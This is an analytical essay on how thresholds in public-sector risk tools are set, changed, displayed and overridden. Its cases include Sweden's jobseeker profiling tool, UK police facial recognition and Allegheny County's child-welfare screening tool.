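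Rambjer holds that the score isn't a probability, but Bennmarker and colleagues describe it as an estimated probability, the sum of the probabilities of two of the 14 outcomes that the model predicts. Adding them is valid if the two outcomes don't overlap. The result could still be badly calibrated, and Berman and colleagues know of no published test of its calibration.

### Volumes and budgets

By setting these thresholds, the service decides how many people can enter the programme and how to divide the places between the newly and the long-term unemployed. In 2020, the programme's first year, the service planned for an average of 6,500 participants a month but had just under 3,000.

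Bennmarker and colleagues attribute the shortfall largely to the thresholds favouring one group of jobseekers while the service mostly scored another. Until 25 May 2020, nobody registered for less than 90 days could enter the programme. The service then changed the thresholds, but more than 90% of the newly registered people it scored that year were still rated too near the job market. Among people who had registered before the programme began, 37% of those scored got a positive recommendation. Case workers scored far fewer people from this group, however, because they had to deal first with the many new jobseekers the pandemic had brought in. They also turned down some positive recommendations. The service changed the thresholds again on 8 December.

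The service had tried to find more candidates without changing the thresholds. Head office ran a similar but not identical tool on people who were already registered, and sent case workers lists of those who would probably qualify. The real tool then gave a "no" for some of the people on the lists, which frustrated the case workers who had contacted them. Until 20 August, a software fault also made the tool read the wrong data on disability and country of birth, and treat some foreign-born jobseekers as Swedish-born. As a result, people whom the service considered too far from the job market entered the programme by mistake, although nobody had changed the thresholds.

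The service set a threshold, waited to see how many people came through, and then adjusted the threshold, rather than ranking jobseekers and filling a fixed number of places. The advantage was that a jobseeker's recommendation didn't depend on who else had registered that week. The drawback was that the service could hit its target only by correctly predicting how many people its staff would score, what scores those people would get, and how many recommendations case workers would accept.

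The programme later grew from about 6,000 participants to around 70,000 at its peak. According to Egebark and colleagues, the service changed the thresholds mainly to control the number of participants, at first to raise it to a sufficient level and later to reduce it to what the budget allowed. In some periods, providers received people in a fairly strong position in the job market, while in others they received mostly the long-term unemployed. A jobseeker's chance of a place therefore depended partly on the programme's budget at the time a case worker assessed them.

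### The change of September 2022

Rambjer's data show one of these changes. From 1 January to 7 September 2022, the cut-off for searching alone stayed at 0.2 for the first 250 days of unemployment. From 8 September, it stayed at 0.2 for only 180 days and then rose with each further day. For a jobseeker who had been unemployed for 240 days and scored just above 0.2, the tool would have recommended searching alone on 7 September and job search assistance, the kind of help that Prepare and Match provides, a day later.

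The table gives the recommendations for the jobseekers in Rambjer's data, all of whom dealt with the service's central offices.

| Recommendation | 1 January to 7 September | 8 September to 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 66,661 (95.6%) | 34,674 (84.3%) |
| Job search assistance | 20 (0.03%) | 4,953 (12.0%) |
| Intensive support | 3,023 (4.3%) | 1,511 (3.7%) |

Recommendations for job search assistance rose by almost 5,000 after the cut-off moved, but most of the increase might have happened anyway. The data cover people whose unemployment began in 2022. Somebody who lost a job on 1 January had been unemployed for 249 days on 7 September, so almost nobody in the data could have reached the 250-day mark under the old rule. (The 20 early recommendations came from a randomised trial, described below.) By the autumn, many of these people had been out of work much longer. The data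 contain 418 assessments from before the change of people who had been unemployed for at least 180 days, and 5,368 from after it.

The new rule brought help forward by up to 70 days for some people. Counting them would mean applying the old cut-off to the autumn's jobseekers and seeing whose recommendations changed. An agency that keeps its scores can do this in an afternoon, either before or after it changes a threshold.

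### What case workers can see

Case workers had little chance of recognising such a change. Their screens show the recommended category and the ten most important factors, ranked, but not the score or the chart of thresholds. Jobseekers see only the top four factors. Berman and colleagues found no mention of thresholds in the explanations of individual decisions, the general information on the service's website or the case worker manuals they studied, though they acknowledge that staff may have heard of them another way. *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, the Swedish Public Employment Service's web page for jobseekers, lists the data the tool uses and its three levels of support and explains that an employment officer makes the decision, but gives no cut-offs.

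Even the list of factors is misleading, because the software always puts the length of unemployment first, whatever its importance in the case. It estimates the rest with a method that can produce different explanations for the same prediction. One case worker complained, in Berman and colleagues' translation, that "one cannot really figure out why one got that decision".

Berman and colleagues give the example of two long-term unemployed people, one with an estimated 5% chance of finding work and the other with 45%. The tool puts both in the category of people too far from the job market, but the second is very close to the threshold for Prepare and Match. A case worker who disagrees with the tool has a much better argument in the second case, and the jobseeker has a better reason to appeal, but neither can tell how close a case is to the threshold.

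The service may have had reasons for not showing the numbers on screen. A jobseeker who learns that the estimated chance of work is 5% might give up. The estimate is also hard to explain, because it leaves out how long the person has already been unemployed. Berman and colleagues suggest including that factor in the model so that the service could use a single scale. The service could then inform a jobseeker by letter that the estimate is 60% and that the programme is currently open to people between 15% and 80%. They also suggest telling jobseekers about past changes to the thresholds, at least when a change affected the decision.

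When the researchers asked for access to the model, the service refused, citing the risk that people would manipulate their answers or attack the system. Manipulation is possible, since the service couldn't verify what jobseekers reported about themselves. Staff could also manipulate answers. The Wisconsin case workers who edited foster-care assessments could do so effectively because they knew which answers produced which result. But this is mainly a reason to hide how the model weighs each answer. A case worker who knows only that a jobseeker missed the threshold by two points can tell that the case is borderline, but still has to guess which answer would change the result.

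Since April 2023 the service has used a new model that directly takes the length of unemployment into account. Case workers may now depart from any recommendation without asking a committee, which gives them more power over individual cases, but the agency still controls the thresholds.

### Coin tosses at the threshold

The service built an experiment into the thresholds of the original programme. It created a narrow zone around each of the four cut-offs (the upper and lower thresholds and the two boundaries between levels A, B and C). Within each zone, the software chose at random, with equal chances, between the recommendations on either side. About 240,000 jobseekers fell into these zones between September 2020 and December 2022. Case workers saw only the resulting category, so they could not tell from their screens which recommendations had been chosen at random.

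Two people with the same score could get different recommendations, which Berman and colleagues count as a breach of equal treatment, though they accept that the knowledge gained might justify it. The breach was also fairly minor, because the service had no strong reason to prefer either recommendation for a person right at a threshold, and moving the threshold slightly would have reversed the recommendation.

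In return, the service got a direct measure of what happens to people near the thresholds, which few agencies have. Egebark and colleagues compared everyone randomly assigned to Prepare and Match with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they took part. At the upper threshold, the alternative was limited support while people searched alone. At the lower threshold, it was more intensive support from the service itself. At both thresholds, Prepare and Match cost more and produced no clear improvement in earnings or lasting employment. Slightly more people had some earnings after six months, but the difference had disappeared by twelve. Paying providers more for a jobseeker made no difference to the results either.

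These findings are useful for choosing a threshold. At the upper threshold, they suggest that the service could have left more people to search alone and saved money without reducing employment. It might still have wanted to help those people because of their need, but it could no longer count on a measurable benefit. The experiment doesn't show that the programme was useless for everyone, since people in the middle of the band were all assigned to some programme. Because some people assigned to Prepare and Match never joined it, the effect on actual participants could be larger than the measured effect.

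During the experiment, the service adjusted its thresholds to fit volumes and budgets. The evaluation appeared in October 2024, eighteen months after the service had replaced the programme with a revised version.

### Why a rule that helps everyone is right more often

The service measured the tool's accuracy at 68% and called this relatively high. Berman and colleagues point out that a rule treating every jobseeker as needing support would have been right 82% of the time. This gap has more to do with where the thresholds were than with how well the model predicts.

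The service counted a recommendation to search alone as correct if the person had a job six months later, and either of the other two recommendations as correct if the person was still unemployed. Since 82% of the jobseekers in the test were still unemployed, predicting unemployment for everyone would have been right 82% of the time. The tool classified about 67% of those who stayed unemployed as needing support, and Berman and colleagues estimate that it did the same for roughly three in ten of those who found work. For 1,000 jobseekers, these rates give approximately the following results.

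| Of 1,000 jobseekers | The tool | Support for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Still unemployed, judged to need support | 550 | 820 |
| Still unemployed, judged not to need it | 270 | 0 |
| Found work, judged not to need support | 130 | 0 |
| Found work, judged to need it | 50 | 180 |
| Correct judgements | 680 (68%) | 820 (82%) |

The tool classified about 600 of the 1,000 people as needing support. A perfect model limited to 600 would select only people who were going to stay unemployed and correctly exclude the 180 who were going to find work, but it would also exclude 220 who needed help. It would be right 78% of the time, less often than the rule that helps everyone. Improving the model could not close that gap without changing the number of people classified as needing support.

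Choosing 600 people at random would be correct about 56% of the time, close to the 57% that the service reports for random classification. The model is therefore much more accurate than chance, but still far below the 78% that was possible.

The service could also have raised its accuracy without changing the model. Of the 400 people judged not to need support, 270 stayed unemployed. If the service had moved the threshold to include 100 of them, even chosen at random, it would have corrected about 67 mistakes and made about 33 new ones, raising accuracy by three or four percentage points. It would also have needed to find support for those 100 people. Accuracy doesn't account for this extra support, so it is a poor guide to where the threshold should be.

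The 68% also measures only how well the tool separates people who need support from people who don't. As far as Berman and colleagues know, the service hasn't published figures on how well the tool distinguishes people suited to Prepare and Match from those who need something more intensive.

The tool's results also varied widely between groups, which the overall figure doesn't show. Among jobseekers with disabilities, the tool classified 87% of those who stayed unemployed as needing support, but also roughly 79% of those who found work. Among young people who stayed unemployed, it classified only 47% as needing support. Some of the case workers whom Bennmarker and colleagues interviewed had already complained that the tool was turning away young people who needed the programme, and the service's own figures suggest that they had noticed a real problem. But the service showed case workers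 neither the error rates nor the threshold, so they could only report an impression.

### Police forces and the face-matching threshold

In the United Kingdom, police users of a facial recognition system got its threshold changed. The system searches the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Its users are trained operators, not case workers, and it suggests who a person is rather than what will happen to them, but the threshold works in much the same way. An operator submits a picture of a suspect, and the software returns the photographs that resemble it closely enough to pass the threshold.

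*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reconstructs what happened from internal police documents. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, which found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or somebody aged 40 or under. Police chiefs learned of this in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the heads of the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the differences between groups were much smaller.

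With the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had greatly reduced the bias, but also recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". One complaint was that a previously effective tactic now returned "results of limited benefit".

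Out of every 1,000 searches, about 420 that would have produced a possible match no longer did. How serious this loss was depends on how many of those 420 would have found the right person. If most would have returned only strangers who looked like the suspect, the higher threshold saved officers a lot of wasted work and spared innocent people some police visits. If a third would have included the real suspect, the forces had a strong case against the higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey give no figure for this, and without one, nobody can tell from the drop in leads which threshold was better.

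A later test by the same laboratory found that, at certain settings, the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The Home Office said the problem was limited to certain circumstances. Both could be true, because the size of the gap depends on the threshold. If the software tends to give higher similarity scores to images of two different Black women than to images of two different white women, a low threshold will produce many more false matches for Black women, while a very high one will produce few for either group. The public can't tell which situation applies, because the Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists what threshold the police now use.

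The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had already acted by buying a new algorithm, which had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests. It planned further tests for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to come into use that year, with the old system running until then. It also stressed that trained officers carefully review the results before anyone takes further action. This review offers some protection, but the software selects faces because they look alike, so officers are reviewing the cases where mistakes are easiest to make.

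By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, but it is unknown how many people they have questioned after a wrong match. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded that meaningful oversight requires the timely publication of research, and asked the Home Office to consider how it would keep regulators informed about risks of bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

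The forces had no formal vote on the threshold. Unlike the Swedish case workers, however, they could see the effect of the change as soon as their searches came back empty, and they could complain to a national body that had the power to reverse it. The people whom the system might wrongly identify could do neither. They could not have objected when the council lowered the threshold again, because the bias was not made public until more than a year after the police chiefs learned of it.

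## How thresholds are built into code and deployment

The Swedish thresholds were numbers that head-office staff could look up and change. In many systems, the line between two recommendations depends on several settings, some of which don't look like thresholds. Software rescales the model's raw output, compares it with a cut-off, checks further conditions, fills in part of a form and selects what to display. A change at any of these steps can alter which families a county investigates.

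The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the best-documented example. The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that state law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. The tool therefore affects only reports outside that definition, which mostly allege neglect and made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A case worker known as a call screener takes the report and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves the recommendation.

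### From the model to the screen

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*) built the tool's second version by training a model on reports from 2010 to 2014 that the county had investigated. The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and its raw output is a probability for each child on a report.

Developers can build a judgment about which errors are worse into a model's training. One of the four models the team tried counted each removal 4.43 times as heavily as each child who stayed at home. This weight multiplies the predicted odds, so the model would give a child with an 18% chance of removal a score of about 50%. A programmer who then set the threshold at 50% would in effect be using a threshold of 18%, which under the cost rule treats a miss as about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The developers chose the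 weight because the model performed well with it, and they don't mention anyone at the county comparing the two harms.

The county adopted a different model, a regression that discards predictors that add little. The software then converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of the children's records in the development data. This conversion would have removed most of the weight's effect anyway, because it keeps only the order of the cases, and multiplying everybody's odds by the same number doesn't change that order.

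A score of 20 therefore means that a child's predicted risk is in the top 5% of those older records. In the test data, about 55% of the children who scored 20 were removed within two years, far from the near-certainty that "20 out of 20" might suggest. The county can move the threshold only in whole points, and lowering it from 18 to 17 takes in another 5% of children's records.

The screener sees only the highest score among the children on a report. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children's records, but the 2019 high-risk rule applied to about 24% of reports because one high-scoring child is enough to trigger it. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a report about three children would have a 39% chance of including at least one score of 18 or more (1 − 0.85³). The real figure is lower because siblings share parents and a family history, but a large family is still more likely than a small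 one to reach the threshold.

Under the first version of the tool, a placement score (the predicted risk of removal) of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", which a supervisor could override. The county has since added age conditions. As the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the rule in April 2024, a report is "high-risk protocol" if its score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16. It is "low-risk protocol" if its score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven.

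In both cases the screen shows the label instead of the number, and the software sets the default decision on the form to "screen in" or "screen out". Supervisors can override this default and regularly do. For every other report, the screener sees the number and the form has no default.

The scores also appear in coloured bands. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, list these as low (1–9), medium (10–14) and high (15–20), and explain that they have no direct effect on the decision. The bands don't match the protocols. For example, if a report has a top score of 11 and the children are eight and eleven years old, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and a default to close the report. If there is also a five-year-old with a lower score, the screener sees an 11 in the medium band and no default. That difference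 may be sensible, since a small child is easier to hurt and less able to ask for help, but "low" has different meanings in the bands and the protocols.

As in Sweden, the label also doesn't show how close a case is to the threshold. A supervisor who sees "high-risk protocol" can't tell whether the case scored 18 or 20.

The county also decides who sees the score. It states that investigators and other caseworkers never see it after the screening decision. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports a different account from the lawyer for two parents whose baby the county had taken into custody. The lawyer said the parents' caseworker told them that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". If that account is accurate, the label reached someone who was not supposed to have it, and may have influenced decisions that the threshold was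 not designed for.

A threshold has no effect if the score arrives after the decision. In the spring and summer of 2019, the county worked to process reports on the day they came in, partly because screeners were likely to close some of them before a score existed.

Another county uses a similar tool from the same developers without a default. According to *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment there, workers see the score only in team meetings, where they discuss each report until they all agree on a response. Such a team can choose its own effective threshold and change it from week to week.

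### Design choices presented as technical

Gerchick and colleagues audited the Allegheny tool for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, using data and model weights that the county had given them. Their report, *The Devil is in the Details*, argues that developers made policy decisions while appearing to make technical ones. For instance, one threshold determined which facts about a family the model would use, and the tool's first development report called it "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error".

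The auditors illustrate this with an invented family whose children are 5, 10 and 15 years old and have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old. The software uses the highest score, so the family is labelled "high-risk protocol" because of a teenager whom nobody has reported as a victim. If it displayed the alleged victim's score, the screener would see a 5. The county has a reason to look at every child, since its staff had to assess all the children on a report even before the tool existed, but it could have done so by showing all three scores.

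When the auditors applied the high-risk rule to the 2010–2014 data, it labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. As with groups A and B, different base rates could produce such a gap even with a well-calibrated score. But the auditors also found that when children were scored individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black children received most scores. The disparity grew sharply once the software gave each household a single score, although the model and the cut-off stayed the same. Household size didn't explain the gap either, because Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

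The choice of data can also work like a change of threshold. The auditors found that when records were otherwise identical, an alleged perpetrator's history with the county's behavioural health services raised the score by between zero and three points. Where it adds three points, a child who would otherwise score 15 reaches 18, so the cut-off for that family is effectively 15. Parents who pay for private treatment don't appear in the county's data, so they don't get the extra points.

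The county would lose little accuracy by dropping such data. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was removed above one who was not. Yet the share of families with a juvenile probation record who were labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. Because AUC measures ranking over all cases, it can barely change even when many families near the cut-off get a different label. Somebody therefore has to decide on other grounds whether old probation records should count against a family.

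The audit covers a version of the model that the county had already replaced when the audit appeared, and most of its results come from reports that were then about ten years old. The auditors believed that several of the choices they criticised also shaped the newer version.

They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. On a related point, the county told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that it knew of no concerns about its disability-related variables from earlier evaluations or community feedback, and that these variables helped to predict removal. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's designers, told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerised or manual, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. She added that the tool "is advisory only".

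That last statement is true of the formal decision, but a high-risk report reaches the supervisor with "screen in" already selected. In 2019, a supervisor had to write a justification to close the report but not to accept the preselected option.

The county's fullest defence is its April 2024 review of research, which doesn't cite the audit. The review argues that the tool reduced racial disparities, citing a fall from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points in the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates among the highest-risk reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to build the tool, also find that the gap across all the reports they studied shrank by 3.3 points. These findings don't contradict the audit, because a tool can reduce disparities even if it could easily have been designed to be fairer. The county compares decisions made with the tool to decisions that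 screeners made without it, whereas the auditors compare the tool with other ways of designing it.

### What changed between versions

The county has changed both the model and the rules attached to it, sometimes on the same day.

| Date | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Version 1 predicts removal and, separately, repeat reports | Placement score of 18 or more: mandatory screen-in |
| 29 November 2018 | Version 2 predicts removal only | High-risk and low-risk protocols. Low-risk means 10 or less, with all children at least 12 |
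| 23 July 2019 | New data and new weights | No change recorded |
| 26 October 2019 | No change recorded | Low-risk now means 12 or less, with all children at least 7 |

Version 1 displayed the higher of its two predictions. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, and a younger child scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15. A screener could therefore see a 19 that did not trigger the mandatory rule because it came from the repeat-report model. The developers dropped that model partly because its high scores could reflect custody disputes, in which relatives repeatedly call the hotline about the same issue.

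Version 2 added birth records and the allegations in the current report. Screeners had always relied heavily on the allegations, and the developers thought that leaving them out might have made the first version less credible to screeners. The developers also dropped all the public-benefit records, which had changed since the original data collection, and most of the diagnosis data, because health services had since changed how they classified diagnoses.

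The county kept the threshold of 18 when it changed models, but the 2017 and 2019 scores were calculated differently and from different data. The threshold therefore did not necessarily select the same families in both years.

The October 2019 change altered the rule but not the model. Before the change, the screener for the family with children of eight and eleven and a top score of 11 would have seen an 11 in the medium band, with no default. Afterwards, the screener would have seen "low-risk protocol" on a form already set to close the report. The developers had calculated that the original rule would cover 4% of reports. After the change, 8.7% of the children in reports that the tool could affect fell into the low-risk protocol. The two figures count different things in different years, but the new rule probably covered at least twice as many cases as the old one.

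Screeners and supervisors kept the same formal powers, and only the default changed. A supervisor who wanted an investigator to visit this family could have approved the visit in September, but by November had to override the default.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain people or release them while their cases proceed. The tool originally recommended either detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017, though officers could still override the tool. An officer who released someone with no criminal record and a settled family had previously been following the recommendation, but now had to override it. The agency could therefore push decisions towards detention without reducing officers' authority or changing how the tool estimated risk.

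### How a threshold moves when nobody edits it

A cut-off can stay the same for years while the share of reports it flags changes. For example, a county might investigate every report scored 20, a score that originally meant the top 5%. Out of 1,000 reports, it would flag 50, and 25 of those would end in a removal. Some years later, the same rule might flag 80 out of 1,000 reports (8%), even though nobody has changed the software.

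One possible reason is that more families are in serious trouble. If 40 of the 80 reports would end in a removal, a flag means the same as before and the county needs more investigators. Another is that the records have grown, perhaps because the county connected a new database, and families who used to look unremarkable now have a history on file. If only 28 of the 80 would end in a removal, a flag now means a 35% risk, as if somebody had lowered the threshold.

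The county could redraw the scale so that 20 again means the top 5%, which would bring the number of flags back to 50. That makes sense if the records have grown. But if families really are in more danger, a change described as routine maintenance would lead the county to close 30 reports that it would once have investigated.

Something similar happened in Allegheny on a smaller scale. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied the same scoring model to children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the county had a tool, and to children reported after October 2019. The high-risk protocol covered 22.0% of the earlier group and 25.4% of the later one. It covered nearly 700 more of the 20,114 later records than it would have at the earlier rate. The share in the low-risk protocol fell from 12.4% to 8.7%.

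A rise in real risk would look the same in their figures as a change in records or in who calls the hotline. The share of children whose families already had an open case rose from 12.8% to 15.1%, which suggests that the mix of families changed. The pandemic also began partway through the later period, closing schools and reducing the number of reports.

Retraining a model can have the same effect immediately. When the developers of version 2 compared four candidate models, they applied the same high-risk rule (a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger) to the same test reports. The share flagged ranged from 23.4% to 26.2%, depending on the model. At 11,751 reports a year, that is a difference of about 330 reports.

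The low-risk rule varied more across models. With a simple logistic regression, it covered 9.2% of reports, and 16.4% of those later ended in a removal. With the model the county chose, it covered 4.1% of reports, and 7.6% of those ended in a removal. The removal rate under the same "ten or less" standard was therefore more than twice as high with the logistic regression, and a screener could not have known this from the label.

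Missing data can also change which cases reach a threshold. In version 2, the software enters a zero when it lacks the information to calculate a variable. If the jail stopped sending its records one weekend, parents who had recently been in custody would appear not to have been. Where such a record normally raises the score, their children's scores would fall, and some would drop below 18 until somebody repaired the connection. A technical fault did cause the tool to display some wrong scores in its first year.

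An agency can catch much of this by plotting, each month, the share of cases on each side of the threshold and the share of cases just above it that later have the predicted outcome. The first figure is available immediately. For the Allegheny tool, the second takes two years and is harder to interpret, because the tool influences which families the county investigates and so, indirectly, which children it removes. County managers have reviewed monthly reports on the tool's performance since its launch.

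### What a case worker can adjust

A call screener in Allegheny can influence some of these steps but not others.

| Step | Allegheny's setting | What the screener can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each error in training | None reported for the chosen model | Nothing |
| Scale | Twentieths of the 2010–2014 records | Nothing |
| Combining children | Highest score counts | Affect the result through which children are on the report |
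| Cut-offs | 18 and 12 | Nothing, but can report a score that looks wrong |
| Age conditions | A child under 16; all children at least 7 | Correct a wrong age |
| Default | Set by the protocol | Ask the supervisor to override it |
| Display | Label or number | Look up the family's records separately |

Screeners have more influence over the score than it appears, because they control some of the inputs. The tool scores the children in the household and any others the screener adds to the case, then uses the highest score, so adding a child can easily raise the result. From version 2 onwards, the type of allegation that staff record also affects the score. A screener who leaves out a teenager who lives mostly with a grandparent may be keeping an accurate record, or may be trying to move the case across the threshold, like the Wisconsin case workers who edited their assessments.

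Allegheny County does not let screeners change the score, but it has given them a way to report scores that seem wrong or surprising. Several similar reports could reveal a broken data feed or a badly placed cut-off, but only if someone who can change the settings reads them. Some screeners told researchers they felt the county discounted their feedback, according to a 2024 review by the county's Department of Human Services.

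Managers have more control than case workers because they can edit a cut-off, an age condition or a default without the developers' help, and can test the change on stored scores first. They cannot do this if the tool outputs only a category and the balance between types of error was fixed in training. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used such a tool, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), to help decide which arrested people could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Each of HART's hundreds of decision trees voted for high, moderate or low risk of reoffending within two years, and the category with the most votes became the forecast.

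When the developers built HART, they chose the relative weight of its errors so that it would more readily overestimate a harmless person's risk than underestimate a dangerous person's. A custody officer could disagree with a forecast, but neither the officer nor the force had a cut-off to adjust. The force could have required more votes before calling somebody high risk, but the votes already reflected the weights set in training, so nobody could have known how much this would change the balance of errors without testing the tool again. The sound way to change that balance was to rebuild the model.

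Fixing the ratio in training means that somebody must think about it, because the developers have to ask for it before they start, and that nobody can casually change it later to meet a budget. A separate cut-off is easier to correct but also easier to abuse. An agency that wants to be able to correct its mistakes would do better to keep the probability and the cut-off separate and control who may edit the cut-off.

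### Records that make a threshold traceable

Suppose a parent asks why the county investigated her family in November 2019 when it had closed a similar report in September. To answer, the county needs to know which model produced each score, which rule applied on each date and what the screener saw. Three kinds of records can provide this information.

A configuration file is a short list of settings that the software reads when it runs. For the 2024 rule, it would contain the scores 18 and 12 and the ages 16 and 7. If programmers write these numbers into the program itself, perhaps in several places, a manager can't check them without help, and a programmer who changes a number in one place may miss it in another.

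Written descriptions are a poor substitute for checking the software. Vaithianathan and colleagues define the high-risk protocol as applying when a child is "age 16 years or younger", but the on-screen text they reproduce refers to children "under age 16". The 2024 account also uses the lower limit, while Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince use the higher one. A 16-year-old with a score of 18 and no siblings would get a default investigation under the higher limit but no default under the lower one. Only the setting in the software can show which rule the county applied.

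A version log records what was running and when. For a tool like Allegheny's, it should include the model's weights, the nineteen probability cutoffs that separate its twenty scores, the data sources, the rule and the screen design. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince reconstructed much of this history in an appendix to their evaluation because they couldn't compare two periods without it. Version names can also be confusing. The county's 2024 review uses "V3" for scores from July 2019 to December 2020, but the ACLU's auditors use it for a model that replaced the one they received in July 2021.

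A change approval records who requested a change, who approved it, why, and how many cases they expected it to affect. The public history of the low-risk rule includes only some of this information. The county approved the wider rule in late August 2019, but the software kept applying the old one until 26 October. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince give both rules and both dates, but not the names of the people who approved the change or the reason for choosing 12 and 7. The county's 2024 review attributes such changes in general to county leadership, with input from frontline staff and the county's own data analysis. Allegheny County's current public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives no cut-offs.

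The county also keeps the scores. A family's score changes as its records change, so running the tool again a year later may not reproduce the number the screener saw. But nobody can tell from a stored score of 11 whether the screen displayed "11" or "low-risk protocol". The county would also need to store the label, the default, the version of the rule and the final decision.

Before the launch in 2016, researchers tested whether the county's system was running the model correctly. They scored anonymised past cases in their own research environment and compared the results with the scores from the county's data warehouse. The county could repeat this comparison after every change to the model, the data or the rule, and extend it to the label and the default.

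## Overriding a threshold

Case workers can override a tool only where it sets a recommendation or default, and each override applies to a single case. The first version of the Allegheny tool set a default only for placement scores of 18 or more. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, found that staff investigated more than a quarter of reports at every score from 1 to 20, including scores with no default. A screener who wanted to investigate a report with a score of 3 may have disagreed strongly with the tool, but did not override it, because the tool made no recommendation at that score.

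Overrides move the effective threshold only if enough of them go in the same direction. Suppose a county's official threshold is 20%, which flags 200 of its 1,000 reports, and another 70 reports score between 15% and 20%. If case workers also investigate all 70, the effective threshold is 15%, and the county has to staff 270 investigations instead of 200. If they instead use what they know about the cases to close 35 flagged reports and investigate 35 unflagged ones, with scores across the whole range, the county still has 200 investigations and its threshold has not moved. The number of overrides is 70 in both scenarios, so managers also need to know the direction of each override and the score of the case.

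### The cost of departing

Suppose the county uses the 10% threshold that follows from treating a missed child as nine times as bad as a needless investigation. A report scores 12%, so the default is to investigate. On the phone, the case worker learns that the child's bruises came from a judo class, and now puts the chance of serious harm at 7%. Because 7% is below the threshold, the case worker should close the report by the same weighting, but closing it means writing a justification and possibly answering a supervisor's questions.

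Let k be the cost of that effort and scrutiny to the case worker, in the same units as the two errors, and let p be the case worker's own estimate of the risk. Closing the report avoids an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and creates one of p × C_FN. The case worker departs from the default only if the difference is more than k:

(1 − p) × C_FP − p × C_FN > k,

which rearranges to

p < (C_FP − k) / (C_FP + C_FN).

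If k is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 / 10, or 5%. The judo report then goes to an investigator only because of the default, as does every other flagged report whose risk the case worker puts between 5% and 10%.

A default to close has the opposite effect. The case worker investigates only if p is above (C_FP + k) / (C_FP + C_FN), which is 15%. If the county used a 20% threshold, the teacher's report about the seven-year-old would come with a default to close. A case worker who accepted the 14% estimate and thought a missed child nine times as bad as a needless investigation would want to investigate, but would not think overriding the default worth the trouble.

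| Cost of departing (k) | Default to investigate: closes if risk is below | Default to close: investigates if risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | Never closes | 20% |

The bottom row is lopsided because closing a report prevents at most one needless investigation. Once the burden of departing, k, equals the harm of one needless investigation, a self-interested case worker won't close even a report that is certainly harmless. k would have to reach 9 to stop the same person from investigating a child in certain danger. A long form is therefore much more likely to produce needless investigations than to leave obvious emergencies unattended.

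The formula treats k as a fixed penalty, but some of the reluctance to depart may come from the recommendation itself. McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), argue that a recommendation can change what people want as well as what they believe. A mistake made against advice may bring an audit, or may feel worse than the same mistake made while following it. In the county's terms, suppose a missed child counts twice as much to the case worker, 18 instead of 9, if the report was closed against advice. The case worker then closes a flagged report only if the risk is below 1 / (1 + 18), or 5.3%, almost the same result as a k of 0.5.

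The two causes need different remedies. The county could remove most of k by shortening the form, but the fear of blame would remain. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a system that withholds its recommendation in some cases, so that there is no advice to go against.

### Two override rates for the same rule

Before Allegheny County adopted its tool, supervisors made the screening decisions and call screeners only gathered information, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a county-commissioned evaluation. Screeners now recommend a decision, but a screener who thinks a high-scoring report is harmless still has to persuade a supervisor to override the default.

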